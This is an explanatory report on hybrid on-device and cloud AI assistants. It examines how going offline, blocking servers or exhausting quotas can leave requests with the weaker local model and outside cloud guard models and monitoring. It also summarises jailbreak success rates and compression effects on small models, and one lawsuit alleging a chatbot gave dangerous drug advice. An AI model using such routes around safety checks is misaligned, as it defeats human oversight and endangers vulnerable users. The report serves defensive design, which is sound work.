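# When an AI assistant loses its connection: offline use as a way around cloud safety checks

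## How risky requests reach the cloud, and what is lost offline

A hybrid AI assistant runs partly on the user's phone, computer or car and partly on its maker's servers. The device runs a small language model, called the on-device model, which can answer without a connection. Apple announced two such models in June 2026. One has 3 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. The other, for Apple's most capable hardware, has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. Apple's larger models run on servers.

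A cascade is a system in which a model that needs little computation handles most requests and passes the rest to a stronger one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 object-detection system, whose first layer used little computation to reject most of the negative cases and left the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones. In a hybrid assistant, the escalation trigger is the on-device rule or classifier that selects which requests to pass on. Cloud escalation means sending a request that the trigger flags as risky or difficult to a stronger model or a safety check on a server. The local path is everything that handles a request without the cloud.

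Cloud escalation needs a connection. Without one, as in a tunnel or on a plane, only the local path is available, and a user can create the same situation at home by switching off the network. Deliberate disconnection means switching it off so that the local path handles a request, and this has rarely been tested directly. The evidence on routing comes from makers' developer documentation and research prototypes, and most of the evidence on server safeguards comes from ChatGPT and other services that run entirely in the cloud.

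### Routing for quality and routing for safety

A cascade can pass a request to a larger model because the small model would answer it badly, or because a bad answer would be dangerous. The hybrid toolkits that Apple and Google document do the former. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute*, a guide for app developers, recommends the server model for its stronger reasoning and room for longer documents (32,000 tokens, or word fragments, against 4,000 on the device). The developer chooses the model for each feature, and the guide describes no trigger that inspects requests for danger. Google's *Hybrid inference*, a guide for Android developers, lists reach, cost and offline use as the advantages of combining the two kinds of model. It suggests that developers who write their own routing consider network latency, battery level, processor load and query complexity,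 but does not include risk among these factors. Google offers similar tools for Apple and web apps, and its *Build hybrid and on-device experiences with Firebase AI Logic* adds privacy to the benefits. Developers could build a safety trigger on top of any of these toolkits, but nothing in the guides suggests that the toolkits include one.

A system that sends difficult requests to the cloud may not send dangerous ones. In *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained on-device models to decide when to call a cloud model for help. The on-device model earns a reward for solving a problem correctly by itself, and a smaller reward for calling the cloud when the cloud then gets the answer right. A cap on cloud calls during training discourages over-reliance on the cloud. The scheme doesn't account for harm and wasn't meant to, since its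 benchmarks are reasoning problems. But a dangerous question can also be easy, and this training rewards the model more for answering easy questions on the device.

OpenAI does say that it routes conversations for safety, though from one cloud model to another. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced that it would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later confirmed in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison that tests had begun and that the switch happens message by message. Users can't avoid this routing by going offline, because ChatGPT doesn't work without a network connection.

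The clearest example of a device sending requests to the cloud for safety reasons is a research prototype, *SWARM-LLM* (Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath, 2026). Its gateway sits in front of three small local models and has access to a 70-billion-parameter model in the cloud. A light classifier on the gateway looks for high-risk queries and sends any it finds to the cloud model. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposes a similar override for software that clicks and types on a user's behalf. When an action looks dangerous, the router ignores cost, picks the largest model and adds a guard check. *RADE* (2026) argues more generally that a router should weigh how severe a failure would be as well as how good the answer is likely to be.

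Routing for privacy can conflict with routing for safety. *PRISM* (2025) describes a router that measures how sensitive the details in a request are, then chooses between the device, the cloud and a mixture of the two, with the aim of keeping sensitive computation local. A question about someone's medication is both sensitive and risky, so a privacy rule would keep it on the phone, while a safety rule would send it to the cloud. SWARM-LLM has this conflict in its own design. One of its goals is to limit the exposure of personal data, yet its classifier counts leakage of personal information as a high risk, and high-risk queries go to the cloud.

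### One request, online and offline

Suppose a user types, "I've had a few drinks and can't sleep. Is it OK to take one of my sleeping pills?" Alcohol and many sleeping pills both slow breathing, and together they can kill. The assistant in this example is hypothetical. Its first two steps follow SWARM-LLM, and the later ones combine safeguards that AI developers describe for their cloud services.

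1. The escalation trigger scores the message. In SWARM-LLM the score is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the query is high-risk, and a score above a set threshold raises a flag. This happens before the gateway estimates difficulty, so even an easy question can leave the device.
2. The device checks that it has a connection and sends the message to the server, perhaps with the earlier part of the conversation.
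3. On the server a guard model screens the message. A guard model classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe and does not itself answer the user. The server may also look up what it holds about risk in the user's past conversations.
4. The stronger model writes a reply. A good one tells the user not to take the pill and why, asks whether they have taken any already, and says when to call an ambulance. The guard model checks the reply on its way out.
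5. Monitoring software analyses the exchange, and a worrying pattern on the account can bring in a human reviewer.

When the network is off, the first step still runs and flags the message, because the trigger is on the phone. The device then finds no server to send the message to, so steps 3 to 5 do not happen. What the user sees next depends on whether the developer had already written a rule for this case, and on what that rule says.

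Disconnection changes the outcome only for requests that would otherwise have gone to the cloud. If the trigger misses a message, the on-device model answers it with or without a connection. A product that routes for quality alone sends requests to the cloud because they are hard, not because they are dangerous. Even so, a hard request that is also dangerous loses whatever safeguards the server model has when the device is offline.

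The developer can let the assistant carry on without a safety check it cannot reach, which security engineers call failing open, or make it stop, which they call failing closed. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open as a flaw. Its entry, *CWE-636*, covers products that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. According to the entry, the usual motive is to "fail functional", which keeps support costs down, instead of "failing safe". That judgement comes from access controls and encryption, where stopping is mostly an inconvenience. It does not automatically apply to an AI assistant, because stopping could leave someone who asks about pills at two in the morning without an answer.

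Three policies are possible for the flagged request:

- The on-device model answers it as it would any other, which is failing open.
- The assistant refuses it until the connection returns, which is failing closed.
- The assistant gives a reduced answer, a reply limited in content, detail or permitted actions because the cloud is out of reach.

SWARM-LLM leaves this unsettled. Its algorithm answers a flagged query without a network with a "best-effort refusal or local safe response", while its description has the system fall back to the local models' best effort. For the question about the pill, the first could mean a refusal and the second a guess. Timing adds a further complication, because *RADE* recommends that escalation stay possible after the cheap model has answered, in case a verifier then finds a problem. A device built that way may already have a finished draft when its attempt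 to reach the cloud fails, and the easiest thing to do is show the draft.

### What the cloud may supply

How much a disconnected user loses depends on what stood behind the connection, and makers differ a good deal in this.

The most obvious loss offline is the stronger cloud model. It knows more, which matters for a question about drug interactions. Apple (2025) said its on-device model, with roughly 3 billion parameters, was not designed as a chatbot for general world knowledge. The cloud model may also follow its rules more reliably. OpenAI found in its own tests that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better than its quicker chat models.

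One small experiment measured how much safety a cloud model adds. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a tiny on-device model write the first few words of each reply and a large cloud model continue from there. On 80 prompts that a model should not answer directly, the tiny model explicitly refused 31. The cloud model steered 33 of the other 49 to a harmless reply, leaving 16 that were neither refused nor steered. These results overstate what a phone would lose offline. Some of the 49 openings may have been innocuous, since only explicit refusals were counted, and the tiny model, with 28 million parameters, is about a hundredth the size of Apple's smaller one. The experiment does show that a cloud model can repair a reply that has started badly, which is impossible offline.

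A server can also run a larger guard model, or several in sequence. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, summarises how the leading companies screen their traffic. A check that takes little compute screens everything, and a stronger one judges what the first flags. Google's first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, and it passes about 8% of traffic to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI follows a fast topic classifier with a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the response. All the stages of these systems run on servers. Devices can have safeguards too, such as the guardrails on input and output built into Apple's toolkit, but they lack the stronger second check.

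Account history matters because some risks show only across several conversations. A question about sleeping pills is more worrying if the same person wrote about wanting to die last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the service keeps for a limited time and uses only where a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's internal tests on difficult multi-conversation cases, the update improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. A phone could in principle store such notes itself, but according to Google, on-device inference in its Android toolkit does not yet support even multi-turn chat, so the model receives no earlier message unless the app includes it in the prompt.

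Unlike the other safeguards, monitoring works after the reply as well as before it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag accounts or conversations, trained staff review them, and the company can ban the user. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, and it may alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. None of this can happen if the conversation never leaves the phone. Google's monitoring console, for instance, shows developers no data for on-device inference. Some products would lose little of this offline, though. Apple says that its cloud system never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple, which seems to rule out account-level review even when the user is online.

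Finally, an offline device misses any safety fixes made since it last downloaded an update. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* reports that researchers at RSAC, a security conference organiser, got past the filters and guardrails of Apple's on-device model in 76% of 100 trials. They told Apple in October 2025, and the protections arrived with iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. A company can change a filter on its own servers for everyone at once, but each device has to download fixes to its own software. An hour in flight mode therefore makes almost no difference, but a phone that someone keeps offline for months, or never updates, keeps its old vulnerabilities.

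### Malicious requests and sincere ones

A trigger for high-risk requests catches two kinds of people. Some want help hurting others, for example by making a weapon or breaking into an account. Others have sincere questions, mainly about medicine or self-harm, where a wrong answer could injure or kill them.

A lawsuit filed in 2026 shows how serious sincere risky requests can be. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died in May 2025 after taking what the complaint describes as a fatal combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a herbal drug. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, the family alleges that ChatGPT at first declined to discuss drug use, but began giving advice about it after GPT-4o arrived in 2024 and eventually suggested combining kratom with Xanax. Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role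 in teen overdose* adds that Nelson often opened with questions such as "Will I be ok if?". OpenAI denies responsibility and says the model is no longer available and it has since strengthened its safeguards. These are allegations about a cloud model with a working connection, so reaching the server does not guarantee a safe answer.

Malicious and sincere requests call for different treatment offline. Refusing someone who wants to build a weapon delays their plan and harms nobody else. Refusing someone who has already swallowed the pills may leave them with no advice, because they may also be unable to search the web. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says it aims to respond to people in distress with care and guide them towards real-world support, and a bare refusal does neither. Deliberate disconnection is mainly a worry with malicious requests,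 since sincere users have usually just lost signal.

A nurse, a poisoner and a person in despair can all ask for the lethal dose of the same drug, so it is hard for a device to tell them apart. It can at least keep any information it has about the type of request. SWARM-LLM's classifier uses a single yes-or-no flag for privacy leaks, attempts to manipulate the model and harmful content. That is enough when every flagged query goes to the same large model, but offline it leaves no basis for treating a cry for help differently from an attack. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small models, instead sorts requests by intent, and a sign of self-harm risk can activate a specific instruction for how the model should respond. A trigger that reported the category in this way would let a developer choose a separate offline policy for each one.

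## How a product decides it is offline, and who can cause that

An offline policy takes effect only once the software determines that it can't reach the cloud. The software may rely on a status reading from the operating system or on a failed request, and requests fail for many reasons besides a missing signal. A user can cause some of those failures in seconds. The evidence comes mainly from the documentation of hybrid developer kits and from a few developers who measured how the kits behave. Older web and phone documentation covers how software detects a lost connection.

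### What the kits do when the cloud fails

Firebase is Google's platform for app developers. Its AI Logic kit lets an app use a model on the device, a Gemini model in the cloud, or both, and the developer chooses how to combine them. Firebase's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps* defines four modes, and *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Apple apps* describes the same four behaviours.

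| Mode | Device offline | Device online, but the cloud fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only in-cloud | Error | Error |
| Prefer in-cloud | The on-device model answers | Error |
| Prefer on-device | The on-device model answers if it can handle the request; otherwise error | Same as offline |
| Only on-device | The on-device model answers if it can handle the request; otherwise error | Same as offline |

Losing the connection changes which model answers only in "prefer in-cloud" mode. In "prefer on-device" mode, the small model already answers whatever it can, so a user gains nothing by disconnecting. Requests it can't handle, such as audio or very long prompts, fail offline.

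A developer who adds a safety trigger to this kit would therefore decide how the trigger fails by choosing a mode for flagged requests. "Only in-cloud" fails closed, while "Prefer in-cloud" fails open, but only when the device is offline. If Google's servers fail while the phone is still connected, the app gets an error and does not switch to the on-device model.

The web version is looser. According to Firebase's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Web apps*, the "prefer in-cloud" mode falls back to the device whenever the cloud model isn't available. The web kit gained this mode in September 2025, and its release notes (Firebase, 2026) give an offline device as just one example of when the fallback applies. A more detailed Firebase note on the same release limits the fallback to a "network-related error". Both descriptions cover a lost connection, but the narrower one may not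 cover an overloaded server. The web version is also the most mature, having become generally available in May 2026. The Android version was still experimental when the Android Developers Blog (2026) presented it that April.

None of these configuration guides mentions safety where it describes the fallback. Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings* says a developer can set the level at which the service blocks harassment, hate speech, sexual material and dangerous content, but "server-side classifiers" apply those levels, and the guide lists only cloud models as supported. The Android kit has settings for the on-device model's reply length and randomness, among other things, but no equivalent for harm. If a developer has chosen the strictest level for dangerous content, that level therefore no longer applies after a fallback, though the on-device model may have protections of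 its own.

In the kit's Android version, each reply carries a label showing whether it came from the device or the cloud, and the other versions have equivalents. An app could use the label to add a warning or a further check to on-device replies, although Google says only that this information "might be helpful to know".

Apple leaves the offline fallback to app developers. Its larger models run on a server system called Private Cloud Compute, and other companies' apps can use them from iOS 27 onwards. Apple tells developers to retry a request with the on-device model if it fails because the network is unavailable. That advice is half a sentence long and doesn't mention safety. The developer's instructions and tools carry over unchanged, so the switch is easy to program, and nothing in it prompts the developer to consider whether the request was risky.

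Apple's advice for usage limits is different. In a conference talk on Private Cloud Compute, Apple (2026) said that each user has a daily limit, which is tied to their iCloud account and rises with a paid iCloud+ subscription. When a user reaches the limit, Apple suggests disabling the button that sends requests and showing a lasting notice with an option to upgrade. It doesn't suggest switching to the on-device model, even though that model has no request limit. An app that followed both pieces of advice would keep working when it lost the network but stop when the user reached the limit, regardless of how dangerous the request was.

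### Who can cause each failure

The table applies these rules to seven causes. The two Firebase columns describe "prefer in-cloud" mode, because that is the mode where a failure can cause a switch to the on-device model.

| Cause | Who can bring it about | Firebase, Android and Apple apps | Firebase, web apps | Apple's advice for Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Usually nobody, though a user can go where there is none | On-device model answers | On-device model answers | Retry on the device |
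| Airplane mode | The user | On-device model answers | On-device model answers | Retry on the device |
| Blocked server address | The user, or whoever runs the network | Error, if the kit still counts the device as online | On-device model answers | Retry on the device, if the app sees a network failure |
| Timeout | Nobody in particular, or anyone able to slow the connection | Error, if the kit still counts the device as online | Probably the on-device model answers | No specific advice |
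| Server outage | The provider, or an attacker who overloads its servers | Error | Unclear, because Google's descriptions differ | No specific advice |
| Rate limit | The user or the app, through heavy use; the provider, when its servers are busy | Error | Unclear, for the same reason | Wait, then try again |
| Exhausted daily quota | The user, or any app that draws on the same allowance | Error | Unclear, for the same reason | Tell the user, who can wait or upgrade |

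A user can cause most of these failures, and turning on airplane mode takes no technical skill. Firebase's narrower rule for Android and Apple apps does little to stop users from deliberately disconnecting to reach the on-device model, because airplane mode still triggers the switch. The rule mainly prevents the switch when the server is at fault.

The entries for a blocked address depend on how the kit defines "offline". A phone whose owner, employer or school has blocked one server can still reach everything else. If the kit checks whether the phone has a network connection, it will find one and the app will get an error. If the kit treats every failed connection as being offline, the on-device model will answer. Google's guides do not describe which test the Android and Apple versions use.

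Someone other than the user may also block the connection. The operator of a café's Wi-Fi could block an assistant's server, leaving customers' laptops with the weaker model. The customers would still have email and the web, so they might never notice. The harm then falls on people who did nothing wrong, such as someone asking about a medicine.

### How poorly the available signals separate the causes

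An app can check for a connection before it sends anything, but the check can't establish whether a request will get through. According to *WorkerNavigator*, a page on the web developer reference site MDN, the browser's online indicator is probably right when it reports being offline, but it can report being online when there is no internet access. *Detecting When the User is Offline* (2023), a post on the blog text/plain, adds that the indicator doesn't show whether a firewall, security program or browser extension will block a particular request, and that on some platforms it doesn't account for airplane mode. The connection can also drop just after the check.

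Android has a better test. Android Developers' *Read network state* distinguishes a network that is merely set up for internet access, such as hotel Wi-Fi before the guest logs in, from one whose connection the phone has confirmed. Samsung Knox's *How to disable the internet connectivity check* (2024) explains that the phone confirms a connection by trying to reach one of a few fixed Google addresses. Success shows only that the phone can reach the test address, and the AI server may still be unreachable. The phone's owner can also turn the test off or direct it to a different address. Mullvad, a VPN company, describes both options for people who would rather not send that traffic to Google. The owner therefore has some control over a result that might be used to judge their own behaviour.

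Apple's *SCNetworkReachability* marks its old functions for checking a connection in advance as obsolete, because network conditions change too often for the results to be useful. Apple advises developers to attempt the connection instead. That is sound advice for an ordinary app, but it leaves the error message as the main evidence of why a connection failed.

The most detailed test of those messages comes from a developer who posts on Apple's forum as "vocaro". *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?* (2026) describes sending short requests to Private Cloud Compute from a test version of macOS 27 until the service stopped answering. It answered every request until the day's total reached 786, then refused the next within half a second. Apple's kit offers status readings meant to warn an app that a limit is near. The developer took 1,517 of them that day,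 before, during and after the block, and all of them showed usage below the limit and the service available. An app that checked them first would have had no warning of the refusal.

The error message was misleading. It reported a rate limit, which according to Apple's documentation means too many requests in a short time and clears when the app slows down. Speed does not seem to have been the cause. Earlier that day, 501 requests had gone through in a single 15-minute sitting, and the count persisted through a restart of the program and an idle gap of almost five hours. The block was still in place after 40 minutes and had gone by the next check, nearly 20 hours after it began. It behaved like a daily quota, although the kit has a separate error for that. When the developer repeated the experiment at a faster pace on the same software, the quota error did appear, and the status readings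 were still wrong.

These were test versions, which often have faults, but in October 2026 a second developer in the thread reported the same mismatch on the finished release of macOS. The quota error appeared after about 450 requests, while the readings still showed quota remaining. Apple's staff asked for diagnostic files and agreed that a rate limit lasting until the next day would be worth investigating. One of them cautioned against expecting a fixed limit, since a provider may set its limits according to server load. Two developers' reports can't establish how often the problem occurs, but they show that an app can't rely on these readings to determine why the cloud has stopped responding.

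In another report, *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC*, a developer's cloud requests began to fail after 12 to 18 photos, again with a rate-limit error. The logs pointed to a limit on the phone itself, which the app had hit during a text-safety check. An Apple employee guessed that the operating system was restricting work in the background. The request apparently stopped because a safety check couldn't run, yet the app got the kind of error a busy server would return. In *PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel fails to respond*, another user got only a generic error code on a new iPhone, even though the phone showed the cloud model as available.

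Both developers in the first thread settled on a simple rule for handling this. One switches to the on-device model after a quota error. The other, Vocaro, keeps the app on the device after a rate limit and tries the cloud again from time to time. This is sensible for the quiz generator Vocaro is building. In an app that depended on the cloud for safety, the same rule would let a user avoid the check, perhaps until the next day, by using the app heavily and without tampering with the network connection.

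### Why a device cannot prove that an outage was accidental

Better error messages would help with some of these causes. The provider imposes rate limits and quotas, so its server can send an authenticated refusal, which shows the device that the network is working. An app could safely treat such a refusal differently from no response. This approach has a weakness in Apple's case, because the device seems to have stored the first refusal and repeated it without contacting the server again. Vocaro's later refusals came back in about 230 milliseconds, while successful requests took around a second or more.

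A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the app has the same evidence whether a storm brought down a phone mast or the user unplugged the router. The app can look for clues in the phone's network settings, its clock or its record of recent connections. But the owner controls the settings, and if the owner has altered the device's software, the clock and connection record can be false too. Trustworthy evidence would have to come from a source outside the owner's control, and the app can't reach the obvious one, the server.

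Once the connection returns, the provider can tell whether its own servers were down at the time. It can also see that a device made no contact for three hours, but not whether the user was on a flight or at home with the Wi-Fi off.

One apparent solution is attestation, in which a device or app gives a server evidence that it is genuine, usually with the help of its hardware or operating system. Firebase's version is App Check, which Google says helps to ensure that only a developer's "genuine, untampered app" can reach the cloud model. Since July 2026, Firebase has switched it on automatically when a developer sets up AI Logic. Google says its purpose is to prevent unauthorised access and unexpected bills.

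App Check protects the server by letting it reject altered copies of an app. It can't stop an altered copy that never contacts the server, so deliberately disconnecting avoids App Check along with everything else in the cloud.

Attestation could still make deliberate disconnection harder in two ways. The server might give a verified app a pass that expires, so the app must reconnect to keep working, although an altered app could ignore the expiry date. After a reconnection, the server could also trust a verified app's reports more, such as its count of the requests its trigger flagged while offline. Such reports would reduce users' privacy, and some people use an on-device model to keep their questions away from a server.

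Neither measure shows why the connection failed. A genuine app on an unmodified phone can correctly report that airplane mode was on, but the report will be the same whether the user was on a plane or at home. If someone unplugged the router, checking the phone's software can't show who did it, because the router is separate from the phone.

Where misuse of a request could cause serious harm, developers should assume that anyone who wants to use the local path can. How much an attacker gains depends on how much weaker the local path is than the cloud path. The offline rule should depend on what the request could lead to, because the app can estimate that from the text but can't verify why the connection failed.

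### Ordinary reasons to block a connection

People can have legitimate reasons to disconnect, so doing it doesn't by itself suggest bad intent. Some companies sell the ability to keep work off the cloud. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes a hybrid version of Computer, an AI agent made by the search company Perplexity, which divides a task between cloud models and a model on the user's Mac. Before anything leaves the Mac, a classifier there checks for names, account numbers and other private details. If it finds any, the user chooses whether that part of the task stays local. In Perplexity's demonstration, a lawyer updated a legal brief using privileged case files that, according to the company, never left the Mac. A lawyer might block the connection entirely for an afternoon for the same reason.

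Money is another reason to avoid the network. Perplexity charges nothing for text generated on the user's own machine, and mobile data can be expensive abroad. Apple advises developers to consider whether a network is "expensive", such as mobile data, or "constrained", meaning the user has set the phone to save data. An app may therefore avoid the network because of a setting the user chose months earlier and has forgotten.

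Many people go offline without choosing to. In *A case against TN3135 WatchOS restrictions (NWPathMonitor)*, a developer who kiteboards describes a watch that has a solid connection on the beach, a weak one 100 yards out and none at 200. A rule that treated repeated disconnection as suspicious would flag this developer, along with train passengers and people with poor rural coverage.

A product can't reliably identify attackers by disconnection alone, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that 100,000 flagged requests include 100 from people who mean harm, all of whom disconnect first, and that 5% of the other 99,900 requests also come from offline devices. That makes 4,995 innocent offline requests and 100 malicious ones. About 2% of the offline requests are malicious, roughly twenty times the 0.1% rate among all flagged requests, but a product that treated every offline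 user as an attacker would still be wrong about 98% of the time.

The result depends on how often honest users are offline. If only 0.5% of the innocent requests came from offline devices, as might happen in a city with excellent coverage, about 17% of the offline requests would be malicious. The same rule would then most affect people in places with poor coverage, where an offline request is the weakest evidence of intent.

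A sequence of events would be better evidence of evasion than a single disconnection. If the cloud refuses a request, the connection drops, and the same request arrives again within a minute, the user may well be trying to get around the refusal. The device could detect this pattern without sending anything to a server, by keeping a record of the cloud's refusals. Even then, the cloud may have wrongly refused a harmless question, and the user may have lost the connection in a train tunnel while trying again. The device could reasonably refuse the repeated request, but it would not have good grounds to punish the user.

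## How much weaker the safeguards on the device are

An attacker gains from using the on-device model only if it complies with requests that the cloud would refuse and gives useful replies. For someone who has simply lost signal, the danger is that the model may give wrong advice on a question where a mistake could injure or kill. A model's rate of compliance, the usefulness of its harmful replies and the accuracy of its good-faith advice can vary independently, but most safety tests measure only compliance. The evidence comes mainly from experiments on open models, which anyone can download, and from two tests of the model built into Apple's devices. None of these studies compared the same hybrid product online and offline.

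### How often small models comply

A jailbreak is a prompt built to get past a model's refusals. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 open models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories such as fraud, malware and health advice. They put every question to every model both directly and with each of eleven kinds of jailbreak. A separate classifier judged whether each reply was harmful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful reply. The study first appeared in March 2025, and the figures below come from the revised version published in November 2026.

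The attack success rate, averaged over the twelve methods, was above 40% for 36 of the 59 models. When the researchers asked the questions directly, 22 models gave harmful replies to more than half of them. A product that fell back to one of those 22 would need separate filters, because a user could misuse the model without any skill.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B gave harmful replies to 9% of the direct questions, Google's Gemma-3-1B to 23%, and Stability AI's StableLM-2-1.6B to 76%. Jailbreaks narrowed the differences. The attack that worked best overall raised the rates to 63%, 46% and 84%, respectively.

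The researchers also put two larger models through the same tests, which gives a rough idea of what size adds.

| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate, asked directly | Average over all twelve methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 24% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 23% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 20% | 41% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 1.6 billion | 76% | 68% |
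| StableLM-2-12B | 12 billion | 19% | 51% |

If a product ran Qwen3-4B on the phone and Qwen3-14B on its servers, with no other safeguards, disconnecting would barely change how often it complied with harmful requests. With the two StableLM models, disconnecting would quadruple the rate for direct questions. Real products probably lose more protection than the Qwen pair suggests, because their cloud models are much stronger than Qwen3-14B and also have guard models and monitoring.

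Across the 59 small models, size had almost no relation to the average attack success rate (the rank correlation was 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Some elaborate attacks even worked better on the larger models, apparently because those models could follow the instructions. However, *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that vulnerability falls steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families. The findings may differ partly because models in one family share much of their training, whereas models from different developers differ in far more than size. Even so, the Qwen3 figures in the table hardly improve between 4 billion and 14 billion parameters.

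*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* also found that adding a jailbreak to a plain request multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by between about 5 and 18, depending on the model. A model that complies with 10% of plain requests would therefore comply with between 38% and 67% of jailbroken ones. A developer who tests only plain requests will greatly underestimate how often determined users can get harmful replies.

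Training seems to matter more than size. Wang and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large reasoning model, and found an average attack success rate of 29%. The rates were 7% and 2% for two models of the same size whose developers had added examples of reasoning about safety. Training can also make a model less safe. A version of MiniCPM-2B with an extra round of training on the kinds of answers people prefer gave harmful replies to 46% of direct questions, compared with 19% for the version without that round. These comparisons suggest that a phone-sized model can learn to refuse reliably, but attack success rates don't measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests.

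Almost all of this testing took place on a server. To check whether a phone gives similar results, Wang and colleagues installed compressed versions of four models on a OnePlus smartphone and typed in harmful questions by hand. The models still produced harmful replies, and the researchers concluded that server tests are a fair substitute. They published examples from the phone but no success rate, so the check doesn't show how common the problem is on phones. They also ran the models without the filters that a finished assistant might have.

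### What compression does to refusals

Phones have little memory to spare, so developers usually compress a model before installing it. The most common method is quantization, which stores the model's parameters, or weights, at lower precision. The original model typically uses 16 bits per weight, while a 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. For example, if the weights in a group lie between −0.8 and 0.7, the sixteen values can be 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. A model with 3 billion weights shrinks from 6 gigabytes to about 1.5, plus a little for the information needed to convert the values back.

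Each rounding error is tiny, but there are billions of them, and refusals may be unusually sensitive to them. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites earlier research that found refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply and on a single direction in the model's internal activity. If rounding changes the opening from "I can't help" to "Sure", the model is likely to go on to comply with the request.

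In *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (July 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues tested six small models before and after 4-bit compression. They counted how many of ten malicious prompts each model clearly refused. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | Refused, before compression | Refused, 4-bit | MMLU, before compression | MMLU, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
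| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| Granite-4.1-3B (IBM) | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 65.9% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B (Google) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 47.9% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B (Google) | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 57.3% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Microsoft) | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 68.9% | 67.1% |

Ten prompts are too few to establish that a model is safe. A model that complied with a tenth of all such requests would refuse all ten about 35% of the time, and one that complied with a quarter of them would do so about 6% of the time. Gemma-4-E2B, the small version of Google's current open family, refused nine of the ten, which is consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere between about 55% and more than 99%. The test does show that Phi-3.5-mini did worse than Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts of this kind, because chance would very rarely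 produce a gap that large.

The test provides very little evidence about the effect of compression. No model's score changed by more than one prompt, and the Llama model seems to have been the same 4-bit copy in both rounds, since its name and memory use were identical. Phi-3.5-mini refused only two prompts before compression and three afterwards, so the figures don't support the claim Huang and colleagues make at one point that quantization disabled its safeguards.

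Phi-3.5-mini's results also varied between studies. Wang and colleagues found that it gave harmful replies to only 20% of 70 direct questions, and in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* it did better than its size would suggest, although that was the paper's least stable result. The prompts and scoring differed. Huang and colleagues counted every reply without a clear refusal as a failure, while Wang and colleagues used a classifier to detect harmful content. A rambling but harmless answer would therefore have counted against the model only in Huang and colleagues' ten-prompt test.

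Larger studies show that compression can make a model refuse far fewer harmful requests, though it often doesn't. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by between 11 and 68 percentage points while the quality of the model's ordinary text held up or improved. The largest fall was in a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B. A developer who checked only the quality of its writing would probably have approved it.

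The damage depended heavily on the format. Seven of the ten cases came from AWQ and GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit methods that made up only 11 of the 51 combinations. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in all six models. Kaya tested that format on two models and also found no significant change. This agreement is useful evidence for Q4_K_M, although Kadadekar still rejected one of the six copies after further safety checks.

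Kaya's main experiment compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies, and found changes in both directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of 400 jailbreak prompts before compression and 35% after. The compressed copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe on a test of how often a model continues a harmful reply that has already begun. It did so for 18% of 562 requests before compression and 24% after, and human labels suggested a larger rise. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

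Kaya then tested whether the amount of rounding error or its pattern caused the change in behaviour. Shuffling the errors among the weights, or replacing them with random errors of the same size, had almost no effect on average. Reversing the direction of the real errors reversed the change. The pattern therefore matters, and a developer can't predict from the number of bits alone whether a compressed model will refuse less or more.

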